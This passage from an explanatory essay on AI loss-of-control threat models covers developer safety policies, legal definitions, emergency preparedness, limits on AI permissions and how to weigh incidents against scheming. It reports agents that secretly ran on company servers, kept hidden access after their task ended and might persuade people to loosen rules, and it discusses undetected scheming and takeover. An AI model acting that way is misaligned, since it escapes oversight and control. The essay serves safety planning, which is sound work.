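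Acting on expectations makes sense here, because Anthropic admits that it once noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders cannot fully check the decision, since some of the forecasts are secret.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AIs search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AIs. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers this more honest than making promises the company would not keep, but warns that other developers may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

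Thresholds can also become hard to apply just when they matter. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. That month, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out depended on more subjective judgements than the company liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, citing the problem of acting alone in a competitive industry.

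Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It concludes that the company's defences would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that staff know about, but would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from severe, undetected misalignment that affected all of a model's behaviour. The case for safety against such misalignment depends heavily on the claim that it is very unlikely. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

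OpenAI's most prominent recent threshold concerns hacking. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold measures what a model can do, not whether it would do so unprompted, so planners can use it under either threat model but cannot use it to tell which is right.

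*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's more recent account of its safeguards, covers research, internal use and public release, in that order. Starting with research is sensible after July, when the agents caused harm while most of them were running a model OpenAI had not yet released.

### Definitions in law

According to Stix and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control. But the threshold for disclosure is so high that an attack like July's can fall outside the law. This is a problem for both kinds of planning. People planning for a range of attempts need data on small failures, and those who fear a decisive takeover have just as much reason to want reports of near misses, since the AI might do no great harm until nobody could stop it.

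The EU's Code of Practice also requires developers to assess the danger in advance, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk. Developers may therefore have to prepare for a takeover unlike any past event.

A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025 defines the term much more broadly, to include any AI that behaves contrary to its instructions. A shopping agent that made an unwanted purchase could qualify. The Gladstone Action Plan, which Stix and colleagues also quote, applies the term only to an AI so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. The bill's definition would be a poor trigger for emergency powers, and the plan's would be useless for collecting early reports. Governments could use a low threshold for confidential reports and a much higher one for emergencies.

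Companies do not necessarily use the law's definitions either. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and handles SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. An incident could therefore be serious under the company's policy without being reportable under the law, or the reverse.

### Emergency preparedness

An emergency plan is useful only if people can still act. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to make sure in advance that they could cut off what a rogue AI would depend on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity.

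In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for RAND Europe, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They urged governments to agree on a definition and on signs to look for, consider mandatory reporting, and protect whistleblowers. They wanted developers to rehearse how they would raise the alarm and to prepare fast, flexible ways to contain an AI.

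Governments have since acted on some of this. The Future Society, a policy organisation, says California, New York and the EU require incident reporting, but it finds no American federal plan for responding when an AI crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics since February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

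Officials have also begun to practise for AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. Such exercises could be useful even if no AI ever attempts a takeover. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as agents spread.

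Preparation might even deter a strong AI. If a country has backup power and reserves of food and medicine, its leaders are more likely to shut down infrastructure, because doing so causes less harm. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI considering a takeover would then be less certain of winning. Preparation would not help against an AI that had already secured what it needed. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

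### Limiting what AIs can do

Stix and colleagues recommend precautions that do not depend on knowing an AI's motives. They advise officials to consider its deployment context, meaning what it does and where. An AI that transcribes old military records poses far less risk than one that helps select targets. They also recommend limiting an AI's affordances, the ways it can affect the world, such as sending email or opening cloud accounts. They would restrict its permissions to what the task requires. For example, an AI that needs to read a social media site may not need permission to post there.

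The advice treats critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research as high-stakes settings. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

These limits would have given the AI software engineers that secretly ran on their company's servers fewer ways to run unseen, because they would have needed approval to create accounts or start new programs. The same limits would hinder an AI developer more than a retailer, because the developer wants agents to design experiments and train models with little supervision. But sabotage of that work could also do the most lasting damage.

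Stix and colleagues expect the limits to weaken over time. Companies and armies will want to give AIs more freedom because it makes them more useful, and advanced AIs may persuade people to relax the rules or find ways around them. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI could cause a loss of control as soon as something went wrong, and even a well-aligned AI might malfunction. They propose using testing, monitoring, control measures and emergency plans to prevent a loss of control indefinitely.

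Even a small yearly risk becomes large if it continues indefinitely. Convergence Analysis calculates that a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. Limits on weak AIs are therefore most valuable if people use the time they provide to reduce the yearly risk.

### Using both models

Planners can use both threat models for different decisions. The decisive model suits choices that would be hard to reverse, such as training a much stronger AI, letting it build its successor or giving it control of weapons. A developer should have to present a strong case that such a choice is safe before making it. The graded model suits everyday permissions, monitoring, incident reports and emergency drills, where people can usually correct a mistake.

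Lessons from small incidents should then affect larger decisions. A developer might agree in advance to stop training its next model if it found an agent protecting secret access after its task had ended, and to resume only when outside investigators had explained why the agent did this. The developer could also reserve part of its safety budget for dangers nobody has yet observed, so that responding to visible incidents doesn't use it all.

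Someone who expects a decisive takeover will object that these alarms would not go off when they mattered most. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is a schemer, and that a schemer has an 80 per cent chance of getting through a year without an incident, compared with 95 per cent for an honest model. After a year without an incident, the chance that the model is a schemer is still 8.6 per cent. An incident should therefore be able to stop a dangerous decision, but approving one should require other evidence that the model is safe. That evidence is weakest for an AI that hides its aims well.

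People who favour graded planning object, conversely, that fear of a decisive takeover can justify almost anything. If the stakes are high enough, a tiny probability outweighs every visible harm, and no number of years without incident counts against it. Governments might delay useful medical research or put AI under the control of a few officials because of a danger they could not test. Carlsmith accepts that restraint could do more harm than good even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. Governments could guard against this by stating, for each restriction, what evidence would lead them to lift it, but they may not know what evidence to ask for if an AI might be able to pass every test.
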